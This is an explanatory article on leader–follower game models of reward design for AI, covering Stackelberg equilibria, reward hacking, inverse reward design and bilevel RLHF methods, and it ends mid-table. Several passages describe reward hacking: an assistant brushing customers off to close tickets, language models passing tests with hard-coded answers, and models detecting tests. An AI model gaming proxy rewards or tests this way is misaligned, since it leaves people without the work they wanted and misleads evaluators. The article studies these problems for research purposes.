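# Leader–follower models of humans setting objectives for AI systems

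## Leaders, followers and commitment

Leader–follower models belong to game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which one party's best choice depends on what others choose. In these models, a leader moves first, and a follower observes the move and then does whatever serves it best. Economists first used them for firms competing in one market, and researchers now apply them to people who set objectives for artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A developer sets the score used in training, an evaluator sets a test, or a regulator sets a safety rule, and an AI system or a company then adapts to it. If the leader foresaw the adaptation, it gets roughly what it wanted. Otherwise, it may get a high score without the result it wanted.

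### The order of moves

The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg proposed the model in 1934. He modified an older model by Antoine Augustin Cournot, in which two firms decide simultaneously how much of a good to produce and the price falls as their total output rises. Stackelberg supposed that one firm knew the other's decision problem and could work out its reaction in advance. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (Salas, 2025) derives the outcomes of both models. If the profit per unit is 12 minus the firms' total output, its formulas imply that firms deciding simultaneously make 4 units each and earn 16 each. If one firm leads, it makes 6 units and earns 18, while the other does best by making 3 units and earns 9.

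Those 3 units are the follower's best response, the behaviour that scores highest for the follower given what the leader has fixed. The pair of 6 and 3 is the Stackelberg equilibrium, which consists of the leader's best choice when it correctly anticipates the follower's best response, and that response.

In the same example, the leader has to stick to its choice to keep its advantage. Once the follower has settled on 3 units, the leader would earn 20.25 instead of 18 by cutting its output from 6 units to 4.5. A follower who expects this cut will make more than 3, and the leader loses its advantage as both firms return to 4. Commitment is a choice that the leader will not revise after the follower has responded. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, requires that it be absolute and that the follower see it before moving. A leader who announces a plan but remains free to drop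 it gains nothing, because the follower expects the leader to change it.

A leader can also commit to choosing her action at random with fixed odds. Conitzer gives a small game in which the leader earns 1 when both sides choose at once, 2 when she commits to a single action, and almost 2.5 when she commits to slightly uneven odds between two actions. Security planners use such strategies at Los Angeles airport and elsewhere. Random audits of firms have the same structure, since the firm knows how often inspectors come but not on which day.

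In mathematical form, the leader's problem is

$$\text{maximize } F(x, y) \text{ over } x, \quad \text{subject to } y \text{ maximizing } G(x, y).$$

Here x is the leader's choice, y is the follower's behaviour, F measures what the leader cares about and G measures what the follower cares about. Mathematicians call this bilevel optimization, because one optimization problem is a constraint on another. The formula leaves open which y results when two of them tie. The follower need not have wishes, and Salas notes that one can treat the problem as the leader's alone, with the second optimization serving as the leader's model of how the follower will react. This reading suits a neural network better than the picture of two rival firms does, because y is the behaviour that training produces.

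### A support assistant

Suppose a company trains an AI assistant to handle customer-support tickets. In a day, the assistant can either solve 5 tickets or close 9 with a stock reply that helps one customer, after which the other 8 customers reopen theirs. Each solved ticket is worth 1 to the company, so the first option is worth 5 and the second is worth 1.

Training produces a policy, which is a mapping from situations to actions, in this case from customers' messages to replies. In reinforcement learning, the training method discussed here, a program gives the policy's actions a score, called the reward, and adjusts the policy towards whatever scored higher. The company's true objective is what it wants, whether or not anyone can write it down or measure it. Here, it wants customers' problems solved. No database records that directly, so the company rewards something it can count. The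 count is a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for the true objective.

| Behaviour | Value to the company | Score: tickets closed | Score: tickets closed, minus 2 per reopened ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve 5 tickets | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Close 9, of which 8 reopen | 1 | 9 | 9 − 16 = −7 |

If the score is the number of closed tickets, brushing people off scores 9 and solving their problems scores 5, so training pushes the assistant towards brushing people off. If the company subtracts 2 points for every reopened ticket, brushing people off scores −7 and solving problems still scores 5, so training pushes the assistant towards solving problems. In the notation above, x is the scoring rule, y is how the assistant spends its day, G is the score and F is the number of solved tickets. The company changes only the scoring rule, not its own wishes or the assistant's abilities, and looks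 for a rule whose best response gives F = 5. Any penalty above half a point per reopened ticket would work, because at half a point the 8 reopened tickets bring the 9 down to exactly 5.

The number of closed tickets could have looked like a sensible score beforehand. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a score that correlates with the true reward over the behaviour of some starting policy, and shows that optimizing the proxy can break the correlation. Among human agents who never used the stock reply, the numbers of closed and solved tickets would have risen and fallen together. That correlation came from how those agents worked, and training moves the assistant away from that behaviour.

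Researchers call the result reward hacking, which means raising the proxy reward in ways that fail or harm the true objective. Gaming is a broader term that also covers firms. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines two reward functions as hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. Closed tickets and solved tickets are hackable in this sense, because sending the stock reply closes more tickets but solves fewer. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) collects similar real cases, including an agent in a racing game that circled for points instead of finishing the course, and language models that passed software tests with trivial or hard-coded answers.

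### Who leads and who follows

Four leader–follower pairings recur in work on AI. In the one closest to the support assistant, the leader is a designer who chooses a reward, and the follower is a policy trained on it. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, compare the designer to a teacher who writes a grading scheme. If only the final exam counts, students skip homework and cram. The same structure covers systems trained on human judgements, where the designer chooses a reward model (a model that predicts which output people prefer) and the policy then optimizes against it. The roles are a modelling choice, though, and can be reversed. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, describe a method called STA-RLHF in which the language model is the leader and the reward model is the follower.

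A developer trains a model to behave safely, and an attacker then searches for inputs that make it misbehave. Whether this is a leader–follower game depends on timing. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that training against a simulated attacker fits the leader–follower model only if the attacker optimizes fully between the defender's updates. If both learn at the same rate, they are playing a simultaneous game, which has a different solution.

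A regulator leads when it sets requirements and developers decide how to meet them. In the game in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), the regulator first announces minimum levels of safety investment, and two developers, a generalist and a specialist, then choose how much to invest. The model takes the minimum levels as given, so it covers how the developers respond but not how the regulator chooses those levels.

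The last pairing is an evaluator and the model it evaluates. The most similar case in the older literature is a classifier that sorts people, such as a system for approving loans. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of predictions that change what they predict, treats whoever deploys the classifier as the leader and the people it classifies as followers, who change their features to get a better result. For an AI model, the follower is sometimes the developer, who tunes the model until it passes. If nobody trains the model on the test, the model itself can act as a follower only if it can recognize when it is being tested.

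### Three assumptions

The predictions in all four pairings rest on the same assumptions:

1. The leader can commit.
2. The leader can predict the follower's response.
3. The follower optimizes what the leader has given it.

A designer can easily commit to a score within a single training run, because the score stays fixed while the policy changes. Training adjusts the policy to the score, and this does not depend on the policy predicting whether the designer will keep it. Garrido-Merchán lists frozen weights and an unalterable reward model as the machine-learning counterparts of a credible promise. Regulators find it harder to commit because they can amend a rule after firms have invested, and a firm that expects the amendment will plan for the amended rule. Evaluators often keep their tests secret. A follower cannot respond to a commitment it cannot observe, so Garrido-Merchán does not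 count a party with a hidden commitment as a leader.

Prediction errors are harder to notice. Wu and colleagues show that a small error about the follower's reward can sharply reduce the leader's payoff, because the follower's behaviour can switch abruptly from one option to another. Suppose the company had set its penalty at 0.55 points, just above the minimum. The stock reply scores 4.6 and solving scores 5. If customers reopen 7 tickets instead of 8, the stock reply scores 5.15, so the assistant switches to it and solves 2 tickets instead of 5. A penalty of 2 would prevent this, but it doesn't protect against behaviour that the company never considered. If the assistant can word its replies so that only one customer works out how to reopen a ticket, the brush-off scores 9 − 2 = 7, which is more than the 5 points for solving.

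Of the model's assumptions, economists could most nearly take for granted that the follower optimizes, but AI researchers cannot. Skalse and colleagues stress that reinforcement learning often settles on policies that are not the best available by the proxy, and their definition does not depend on finding the best one. Wu and colleagues use quantal response, in which a follower sometimes picks worse options, with a probability that shrinks exponentially as the payoff gets worse. In the ticket example, if each option is weighted by e raised to half its score, a follower facing a penalty of 0.55 chooses solving on only about 55% of days, although it is the best response. With a penalty of 2, the follower chooses it on more than 99% of days. A leader who doubts that the follower optimizes should therefore want a wide margin between the scores for good and bad behaviour, even where a narrow one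 would be enough in theory.

A bad score can also look good when the follower optimizes it only weakly. An assistant that never discovers the stock reply will keep solving tickets under the closed-ticket rule, so the company will see no reason to change the rule. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rise together for a while, and then the true reward collapses as the proxy keeps rising. The follower may also fail to optimize the score because training has made it act on what it believes the grader (whatever scores its output) rewards, a tendency called reward-seeking.

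### What kinds of evidence bear on the model

Theorems establish what follows if their assumptions hold. Skalse and colleagues prove, for example, that when every policy is available, including randomized ones, two reward functions can avoid being hackable only if one of them is constant. Essentially every useful proxy therefore leaves some room for hacking. The theorem does not establish whether a real training run will result in hacking, or how much damage that would do. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) raises the second issue, arguing that the hackability of a pair does not determine whether the resulting policy is beneficial, harmful or disastrous. Cai and colleagues add that formal guarantees are stronger for learning from preferences than for social interaction or long-term change.

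Controlled experiments can test the assumption that followers optimize, because the experimenter specifies the true objective and can see when the proxy diverges from it. Skalse and colleagues report an experiment in which Pan and colleagues built proxy rewards by hand for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five. This result shows cause and effect under the chosen conditions, but it does not estimate how often deployed systems hack their rewards, because the researchers picked the proxies.

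Observing models in use covers the systems people care about but gives researchers less control. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of failures in evaluating language models, cites a benchmark that found exploits in 0.6% of cases for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a variant with further reinforcement learning. The comparison is suggestive because the two models are closely related, but it covers one family under one protocol, and the review does not infer a general effect of scale from differences between models. It asks researchers to state whether the model could inspect the tests or scoring code, how many independent runs they made, how they decided what counted as an exploit, and whether the behaviour persisted once they closed the loophole. Without those details, a higher rate may reflect more opportunities for exploits.

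Field studies of regulated firms are the main source of evidence on commitment, because they involve leaders who can change their minds and followers with money at stake. The better studies isolate the response to a rule by comparing firms it reached with firms it did not, or firms just above a threshold with firms just below it. These studies do not examine neural networks, so applying them to the designer–policy pairing depends on an analogy. They apply more directly to the regulator–developer pairing, where the followers are also companies.

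Case reports, such as an account of one agent finding a loophole or one company dropping a pledge, can refute a claim that something never happens, and they are often the only evidence of the order in which events happened. They don't show how often such things happen, because few people write up training runs and pledges in which nothing went wrong.

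## Choosing a reward for an optimizing agent

Suppose a designer knows exactly what an agent's objective is and what effects its actions have, and can add rewards to steer it. She only has to work out which rewards to add to get the behaviour she wants. Even this favourable case is hard to solve, and the solution can be fragile.

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions available to the agent in each state, the probability of each next state, and a reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. For a driver in a city, the states are junctions, the actions are turns, and the reward might be time saved.

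Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, turn this into a leader–follower game. The agent has a reward function R_A and the designer has another, R_D. The designer moves first and announces bonuses b, none of them negative, which add up to no more than a budget C. The agent then picks the policy with the highest expected total of R_A plus b, and the designer collects R_D from whatever that policy does:

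$$\max_{b}\; V(\pi, R_D) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi \in \arg\max_{\pi'} V(\pi', R_A + b), \quad b \ge 0, \quad \sum_{s,a} b(s,a) \le C.$$

Here V(π, R) is the expected total of reward R under policy π, and b(s,a) is the bonus for action a in state s. Ben-Porat and colleagues consider a navigation app that offers its users coupons for driving on less-used roads, and Wu and colleagues consider a network defender who plants decoys to draw an attacker away from real targets. If the agent has no rewards of its own, as with a policy trained from scratch, any budget is enough, because the designer can offer a scaled-down copy of her own rewards. The budget matters only when the agent already has rewards that favor different behavior.

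Zhang and Parkes studied this problem in 2008 under the name policy teaching. According to Ben-Porat and colleagues, they solved it as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Such programs can become very slow to solve as they grow. A year later, Zhang, Parkes and Chen studied the case where the designer already knows which policy she wants. Wu and colleagues note that the bonuses can then be found with a linear program, which computers solve quickly. Most of the difficulty is therefore in deciding which behaviour to reward.

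### Ties

Suppose an agent gets 3 from option A and 2 from option B. The designer values B at 10 and A at 0, and she pays any bonus out of her own payoff. Without a bonus, the agent chooses A and the designer gets 0. With a bonus of 1 on B, the agent gets 3 either way. The designer then gets 10 − 1 = 9 if the agent chooses B and 0 if it chooses A.

In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, while in a weak one the leader has to plan for the follower breaking them against her. Ben-Porat and colleagues assume that ties are broken in the leader's favour. The formula above does the same, since it lets the designer pick among the agent's best policies.

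A designer who expects unfavourable ties can offer slightly more than 1. A bonus of 1.01 earns her 8.99, and 1.001 earns her 8.999. She can always do better with a smaller bonus above 1, but at exactly 1 her payoff drops to 0. There is therefore no best bonus, which is why a weak equilibrium may not exist. In practice she loses almost nothing, and Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that a tiny extra bonus breaks the tie in her favour whenever the agent cannot return to an earlier state and one of the tied policies is strictly best for her.

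The remedy works only if the designer has some budget left after creating the tie. Wu and colleagues use the same payoffs of 3 and 2 in a small grid world where her budget is exactly 1. She can create the tie but has nothing left to break it, so she gets the maximum payoff if the agent favours her and zero if it doesn't. They also give an example where no budget can break the tie. Two equally good routes lead to a single rewarded square, and the designer cares which one the agent takes but can place a bonus only on that square. Raising the bonus makes both routes more attractive by the same amount.

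### Agents that make mistakes

Now suppose that the agent sometimes picks the worse option, and chooses B with probability 1/(1 + exp(1 − b)). This is the quantal response model from the previous section, applied to a choice where A is worth 1 − b more to the agent than B. With a bonus of 1, the agent now chooses B half the time, whereas before the tie could go either way.

| Bonus on B | Designer's payoff if the agent optimizes | Chance of B if the agent errs | Designer's expected payoff if the agent errs |
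|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 27% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 9 or 0 | 50% | 4.5 |
| 1.01 | 8.99 | 50% | 4.5 |
| 2.8 | 7.2 | 86% | 6.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 98% | 4.9 |

The best bonus is now about 2.8. A larger bonus makes B more likely but leaves the designer with less whenever the agent chooses it, and at 2.8 the two effects balance. Of the 2.8, 1 offsets the agent's preference for A, and the other 1.8 makes mistakes rarer. The best bonus depends on how error-prone the agent is. If the agent is ten times as sensitive to differences in reward, so that the exponent becomes 10(1 − b), the best bonus falls to about 1.4 and the designer expects about 8.5.

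A designer rarely knows the agent's sensitivity, or even its rewards, this precisely. Wu and colleagues therefore look for bonuses that work for many possible agents. In the example, B is a best response for every bonus of 1 or more. A bonus of exactly 1 lies on the edge of that region, and 2.8 lies 1.8 inside it. Wu and colleagues call this distance the margin and prove that the designer's payoff does not change if the agent misperceives the bonuses by a total of less than the margin. With a positive margin, the payoff also doesn't depend on how the agent breaks ties.

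These results hold when the designer is rewarded for bringing the agent to the same states where she can place bonuses. In that setting, a bonus with a positive margin exists exactly when she can get her best payoff without spending the whole budget, and without such a bonus no choice of hers is safe against ties. Another mixed-integer program finds the bonus with the largest margin. In experiments, this bonus improved robustness in every test case with a reasonable amount of computation. However, the designer in this model does not care how much of the budget she spends. In the example, the largest margin would require spending all of it, which makes no sense for a designer spending her own money.

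For an agent that makes mistakes, they prove that the designer still gets at least this fraction of her best payoff:

$$1 - \frac{2\tau \log|\mathcal{A}|}{g\,(1-\gamma)}.$$

Here τ measures how error-prone the agent is, |𝒜| is the number of actions, g is the gap between the agent's best and second-best fixed policies, and γ (the discount factor) is the weight on each later step relative to the one before. The guarantee can be very loose. For a single choice between A and B (γ = 0) with a bonus of 2.8 and τ = 1, the gap is 1.8 and the formula guarantees only 23%, whereas the agent chooses B 86% of the time. In long tasks the formula may give no useful guarantee, because the term subtracted from 1 is a hundred times larger at γ = 0.99 than at γ = 0.

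### Deciding what to pay for

Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that the designer's problem is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. Their proof turns the knapsack problem into a reward-design problem. Chance sends the agent to one of several places, where it can do nothing or take an action that lowers its own reward by a certain amount and benefits the designer. It will act only if the bonus there makes up for that loss, so the designer has to choose where to offer bonuses.

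Suppose there are three equally likely places, where acting costs the agent 3, 2 and 2 and is worth 5, 3 and 3 to the designer, who has a budget of 4. The first place gives the most value per unit of cost, but if she covers the agent's cost there, the remaining 1 unit is too little to cover either of the others, and her expected value is 5/3. If she covers the cost in the other two places instead, her expected value is 6/3 = 2. She can check every combination when there are three places, but 50 places have about a thousand trillion combinations.

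Although finding an exact solution is hard in the worst case, Ben-Porat and colleagues show that good approximations are feasible for two kinds of task. One is a tree, in which each state can be reached from only one other state, though chance may decide which branch the agent follows. They rely on the fact that the smallest bonus that changes the agent's behaviour leaves it no better off. In the A and B example, the agent gets 3 both without a bonus and with a bonus of 1. Because the agent's total at every later state also stays the same, the algorithm can calculate the bonus needed for each change separately. It works back from the end of the tree, dividing the budget among the branches. If the designer may exceed the budget by a small fraction α, she gets at least the payoff that was optimal within the original budget, and the running time grows polynomially with the size of the tree and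 with 1/α.

The other kind of task has no randomness and a fixed number of steps, H. The designer can get the agent to follow any policy that lowers its payoff by no more than her budget, compared with what it would have earned otherwise. The algorithm rounds all rewards to multiples of a small number ε and discards combinations of payoffs that are worse for both parties than another combination. Its solution may exceed the designer's budget by Hε and fall short of her best payoff by up to Hε.

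Ben-Porat and colleagues tested this second algorithm on 10,000 randomly generated tasks, each with five layers of ten states. With no budget, the designer averaged 2.5, the result expected by chance, because her rewards were unrelated to the agent's. With a budget of 1, the algorithm did better than its guarantee at every level of rounding and came closer to the optimum as the rounding became finer. The tasks were synthetic, and the designer knew all the agent's rewards. Ben-Porat and colleagues leave learning those rewards to future work.

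### What the convergence results assume

For larger problems, researchers use bilevel reinforcement learning, which adjusts the reward in small steps, each in the direction that improves the designer's payoff. To find that direction, the designer has to know how the agent's behaviour changes with the reward. With a perfect optimizer, small changes to the reward usually have no effect until one makes the agent switch its behaviour completely. Ben-Porat and colleagues say they avoid standard bilevel methods because of this jump.

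Earlier theory avoided the difficulty by assuming that the follower's problem is strongly convex, so that it has a single lowest point that moves smoothly as the leader's choice changes. Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, point out that reinforcement learning problems are not strongly convex. They add a penalty to the designer's objective for any shortfall between the agent's policy and its best one, and then adjust the reward and the policy together. A smaller shortfall requires a larger penalty, which means more optimization steps. They assume finitely many states and actions, and that the agent may start in any state.

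Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025), in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*, instead change the agent's objective by adding a reward, with weight τ, for keeping its choices random. The agent's best policy is then unique and varies smoothly with the reward. When τ = 1, this policy is given by the formula used above for the agent that makes mistakes. Their theorems also assume finitely many states and actions, and rewards that are bounded and change smoothly with the designer's settings.

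*Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026) allows several followers, each of which may have more than one best policy, and subtracts the cost of the payments from the leader's payoff. The leader chooses the payments and the followers' policies together, provided each policy is a best response. Followers therefore break ties in the leader's favor, which is the assumption that Wu and colleagues set out to remove. The algorithm also assumes that the followers' decision processes are known.

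Yang and colleagues and Wei and colleagues both prove convergence to a stationary point, where small changes no longer improve the designer's payoff. That point may be far from the best one. In the example, if the designer starts with no bonus, the more sensitive agent (τ = 0.1) almost never chooses B, so she earns almost nothing. Raising the bonus slightly gains her only about 0.0045 per unit, so a method that stops when the slope is small may stop there, although a bonus of 1.4 would earn her about 8.5. With τ = 1, the slope at the same starting point is about 1.7, and the method would quickly find the peak. The smoothing that the theorems rely on also makes the designer's problem easier, but it does so by making the agent a less capable optimizer.

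### Why a limited agent may need a different reward

So far the agent has had rewards of its own. If it has none and optimizes perfectly, the designer can give it her own objective, and by her standards no other reward does better. This stops being true when the agent is limited. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2010) describes the optimal reward problem, in which a designer who knows how to score the agent's behaviour looks for the reward that leads to the highest score across a range of environments. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) summarizes their finding that the best reward for a bounded agent may differ from the score itself.

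For example, a warehouse robot can deliver a parcel worth 1 now, or fetch a trolley, which is worth nothing, and then deliver a load worth 10. Either delivery ends its shift. If the robot looks only one step ahead, it compares rewards of 1 and 0 and delivers the parcel. The designer can fix this by giving it 2 points for fetching the trolley, although she does not care about the trolley. The reward now describes what she wants less accurately, but it leads the robot to deliver the larger load.

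This kind of fix depends on the robot's limits staying the same. A robot that plans its whole shift would have delivered the load without the extra points. If it earns them every time it fetches the trolley, it will keep returning the trolley and fetching it again, and deliver the load only at the end of the shift. Designers who want to help an agent learn without changing its goal can use potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. The extra reward for each step is the difference between the values the designer has assigned to the states before and after it, so a round trip gains the robot nothing overall. Wu and colleagues note that this leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

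Experiments by Yang and colleagues give some evidence that the true objective is not always the best reward to train on. They trained agents on six simulated tasks, three video games and three walking or running robots, and compared four methods that learn a reward from labelled pairs of behaviour with a standard method that received the true reward. They scored every method by the true reward. The standard method scored highest on five tasks. On the sixth, a hopping robot, it scored about 2,200, while the four learned rewards scored between about 2,450 and 2,800. This is one task out of six, with five training runs per method, so it shows only that the effect can happen.

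On one of the video games, the paper's method made predictions about which of two behaviours was preferable that matched the ground truth only about 54% of the time, compared with about 85% for an older method. The agent trained with the paper's method still scored higher, at about 8,460 against 6,120, though its scores varied widely from run to run. The paper's explanation is that the new method picks a reward partly for the behaviour that reward leads to, while the older one only tries to match the labels.

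### Reading the reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a designer who has limits too. She writes and tests a reward with certain situations in mind, then deploys the agent in different ones. In their example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward doesn't account for it, and a robot that follows the reward literally may drive straight through lava.

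Their proposal, inverse reward design, is that the robot should treat the reward as evidence about what Alice wants. The robot assumes that she was likely to write a given reward to the extent that it leads to good behaviour, by her true objective, in the environment she was designing for:

$$P(\text{written reward} \mid \text{true objective}) \propto \exp\big(\beta \times \text{true value of the resulting behaviour in training}\big).$$

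The number β represents how good the robot assumes Alice is at writing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possible objective, given the reward she wrote. There was no lava in training, so Alice would have written the same reward whether her objective ignored lava or penalized it heavily, and the robot can't infer anything about lava from that reward.

A robot can be uncertain whether lava is harmful and still cross it. Suppose a route through the lava saves 3 points, and the robot assigns a 90% probability to lava being harmless and a 10% probability to it losing the robot 10 points. On average, the route gains 3 − 1 = 2 points, so a robot that maximizes the average takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst objective it still considers possible. Under that objective the route loses 7 points, so the robot goes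 around.

*Inverse Reward Design* tested this in simulated grids, where the training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass and the test map was 5% lava. In the harder versions, the robot had no lava sensor, only 50 numerical readings per square whose averages depended on the terrain. Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that followed the reward literally. Both did worse when Alice's reward relied on a classifier that sorted squares into the terrain types she knew about. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, which misled the literal robots. The robots that used inverse reward design had a harder time inferring her objective because the classifier had already sorted the terrain.

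Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that plans for the worst avoids everything unfamiliar, including good things such as a pot of gold. The method also needs a set of possible objectives that contains something close to the true one, and in these tests every objective was a weighted sum of features. It assumes that the designer's mistakes are random. The experimenters drew the written reward at random in two of the four versions and chose it themselves in the other two. They did not test the method with real people, whose errors may be systematic.

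In leader–follower terms, inverse reward design drops the assumption that the follower optimizes the reward the leader gives it, but still assumes that she wrote that reward for a robot that would take it literally. If Alice knows that the robot will not take it literally, she may write a different reward, and the robot will then be using a wrong model of her to infer what she wants.

Later work gives the robot more evidence from the designer. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each training environment, so she does not need to find one that works everywhere. The method combines these rewards as several observations of one objective. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), by Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, the system shows the designer several reward functions and asks which she prefers, picking the questions whose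 answers will be most informative. Comparing rewards that lead to mediocre behaviour can reveal preferences that a request for the best reward would miss. In the paper's test environments, this substantially outperformed the original inverse reward design method, and the system could infer complicated objectives even when it asked only about simple weighted sums. The designer still has to understand a reward function well enough to judge it, which is harder than comparing two examples of behaviour.

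## Learning the reward from human preferences

People often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a formula that scores answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns a reward from such choices, and it has become a standard way to adapt language models to what people want. The designer still leads by setting the reward, but she must estimate it from data. The answers people compare come from a policy, and training on the reward changes that policy.

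### From choices to a policy

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it to imitate example answers. This gives the reference policy.
2. They draw pairs of answers from the reference policy, ask people which answer is better, and fit a reward model to the choices.
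3. They train the policy by reinforcement learning to score well on the reward model, subject to a KL penalty.

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer y to answer y′ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A score gap of 0 means a 50% chance that the person chooses the higher-scored option, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss on each choice is the negative natural logarithm of its predicted probability, so the loss is 0.69 for a 50% prediction and close to 0 for a confident, correct one.

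The penalty in step 3 is β times the KL divergence. To calculate the divergence, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the policy makes an answer than the reference policy did, and average it over the policy's own answers. The best response then has an exact formula:

$$\pi_r(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The follower multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its score. Real training only approximates this.

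### Data that depend on the reward

The reward model learns from the reference policy's answers, but in step 3 the policy moves away from them. Ackermann and colleagues report that the reward model's score then usually keeps rising while the quality that people see stalls or falls. They prove that if no setting of the reward model matches people's preferences exactly, standard RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons. Fitting such a model to the reference policy's answers puts its largest errors on answers that this policy rarely gives, and training can then lead the new policy to those answers.

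Christiano and colleagues dealt with part of the problem in 2017 by alternating between the steps. They collected comparisons of the current policy's behaviour, refitted the reward model and went on training. Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, object that each refit still takes the data as given, although the reward determines which answers will appear in the next batch. They write the problem as a bilevel optimization:

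$$\min_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{y_w,\,y_l \sim \pi_r}\big[-\log \sigma(r(y_w)-r(y_l))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_r = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here y_w is the answer people preferred and y_l is the other one. The upper level is the reward model's loss, measured on answers from the policy that the reward induces. The lower level is step 3.

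In this formula, the leader's objective is to predict people's choices, which is not the same as giving them good answers. Suppose there are two possible answers, one good and one bad. The reference policy gives each half the time, people always prefer the good one, and β = 1. Ordinary refitting would widen the gap between their scores without limit, and the policy would soon give the good answer almost every time. The bilevel formula stops widening the gap much earlier. When the policy draws the same answer twice, the loss is 0.69 whatever the reward, and a wider gap makes such pairs more common. The loss is lowest at a gap of about 1.2, where the policy still gives the bad answer 23% of the time. Real answers rarely repeat word for word, but two different answers of equal quality also give a loss of 0.69. Ding and colleagues describe this effect as an advantage because it pushes the policy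 towards pairs that differ as much as possible, which makes it explore.

### What it costs to anticipate the policy

To improve the reward in small steps, the leader needs the hypergradient, which is the slope of her objective once the follower has reacted. Let ν be the reward model's parameters, θ the policy's parameters, F the upper-level loss and G the policy's training objective. The implicit function theorem gives

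$$\frac{dF}{d\nu} = \nabla_\nu F \;-\; \nabla^2_{\nu\theta}G\,\big[\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}G\big]^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta F.$$

- ∇_ν F is the change in the loss if the policy stood still. Ordinary reward-model training uses only this term, which is cheap.
- ∇_θ F is the change in the loss if the policy moved. Estimating it takes new answers from the policy and a label for each pair.
- ∇²_νθ G measures how a change in the reward alters the direction in which training pushes the policy.
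- The bracketed matrix, the Hessian, holds the second derivatives of the policy's objective. Its inverse turns the push into the distance that the policy moves before it settles again.

In the example with two answers, ∇_ν F is −0.08 at a gap of 1.2. The rest of the formula adds 0.08, so the total is zero and the leader stops there.

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of policy parameters, so a million parameters give a trillion entries. *REBEL* (Chakraborty, Singh and colleagues, 2023) notes that even a three-layer network for a simulated robot can require inverting a Hessian of this size, and that the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of parameters. For a million parameters, that is about 10¹⁸ operations for each step of the reward model.

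PARL, a 2023 method from an overlapping group of researchers, follows this approach. Shen and colleagues say it improves performance substantially, but note that it needs second derivatives and a strongly convex lower-level problem, which reinforcement learning does not provide. Ding and colleagues add that PARL approximates the hypergradient for robotics, and that such approximations can be arbitrarily bad.

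Several later methods avoid the Hessian. Shen and colleagues penalize any shortfall from the best response, which requires only first derivatives, and they tested this on simulated RLHF tasks. Gaur, Bedi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Global Convergence of Online RLHF with Neural Parametrization*, apply a similar idea to neural networks. For each reward, they train one policy on the reward alone and another on the reward plus a small multiple of the leader's objective. Comparing the two policies shows how the follower could move in the leader's favour, so the method doesn't need the inverse Hessian. The leader trains an extra policy for every update, and the number of samples in their guarantee grows as the error to the power −3.5, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many. They describe the work as primarily theoretical.

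REBEL simplifies the penalty further. It subtracts from the reward model's objective a multiple of the total reward that the best policy would earn under that model. This favours reward models that explain people's choices without giving an optimized robot a very high score. Chakraborty and colleagues report that REBEL learned simulated walking and running tasks from less experience than PEBBLE, a method that refits its reward model between rounds of training.

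SAIL inverts the exact formula for the best response to recover the reward from the policy that is optimal for it. An answer's reward equals β times the logarithm of π_r(y)/π_ref(y), plus a constant for each prompt. Substituting this into the upper level removes the reward, leaving a single optimization over the policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the same substitution but trains on a fixed set of comparisons. SAIL adds a gradient term for the effect of the policy on which answers appear. Gaur and colleagues object that the formula holds only if the policy can set the probability of every answer independently, which a neural network cannot do.

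Ding and colleagues tested three variants. GPT-4 compared each model's answer with the preferred answer in the dataset, and the win rate is the share of comparisons the model won.

| SAIL variant | Gain over DPO, 0.5-billion-parameter model | Extra training time | Phi-3, 3.8 billion (DPO: 34.2%) | Llama-3, 8 billion (DPO: 39.1%) |
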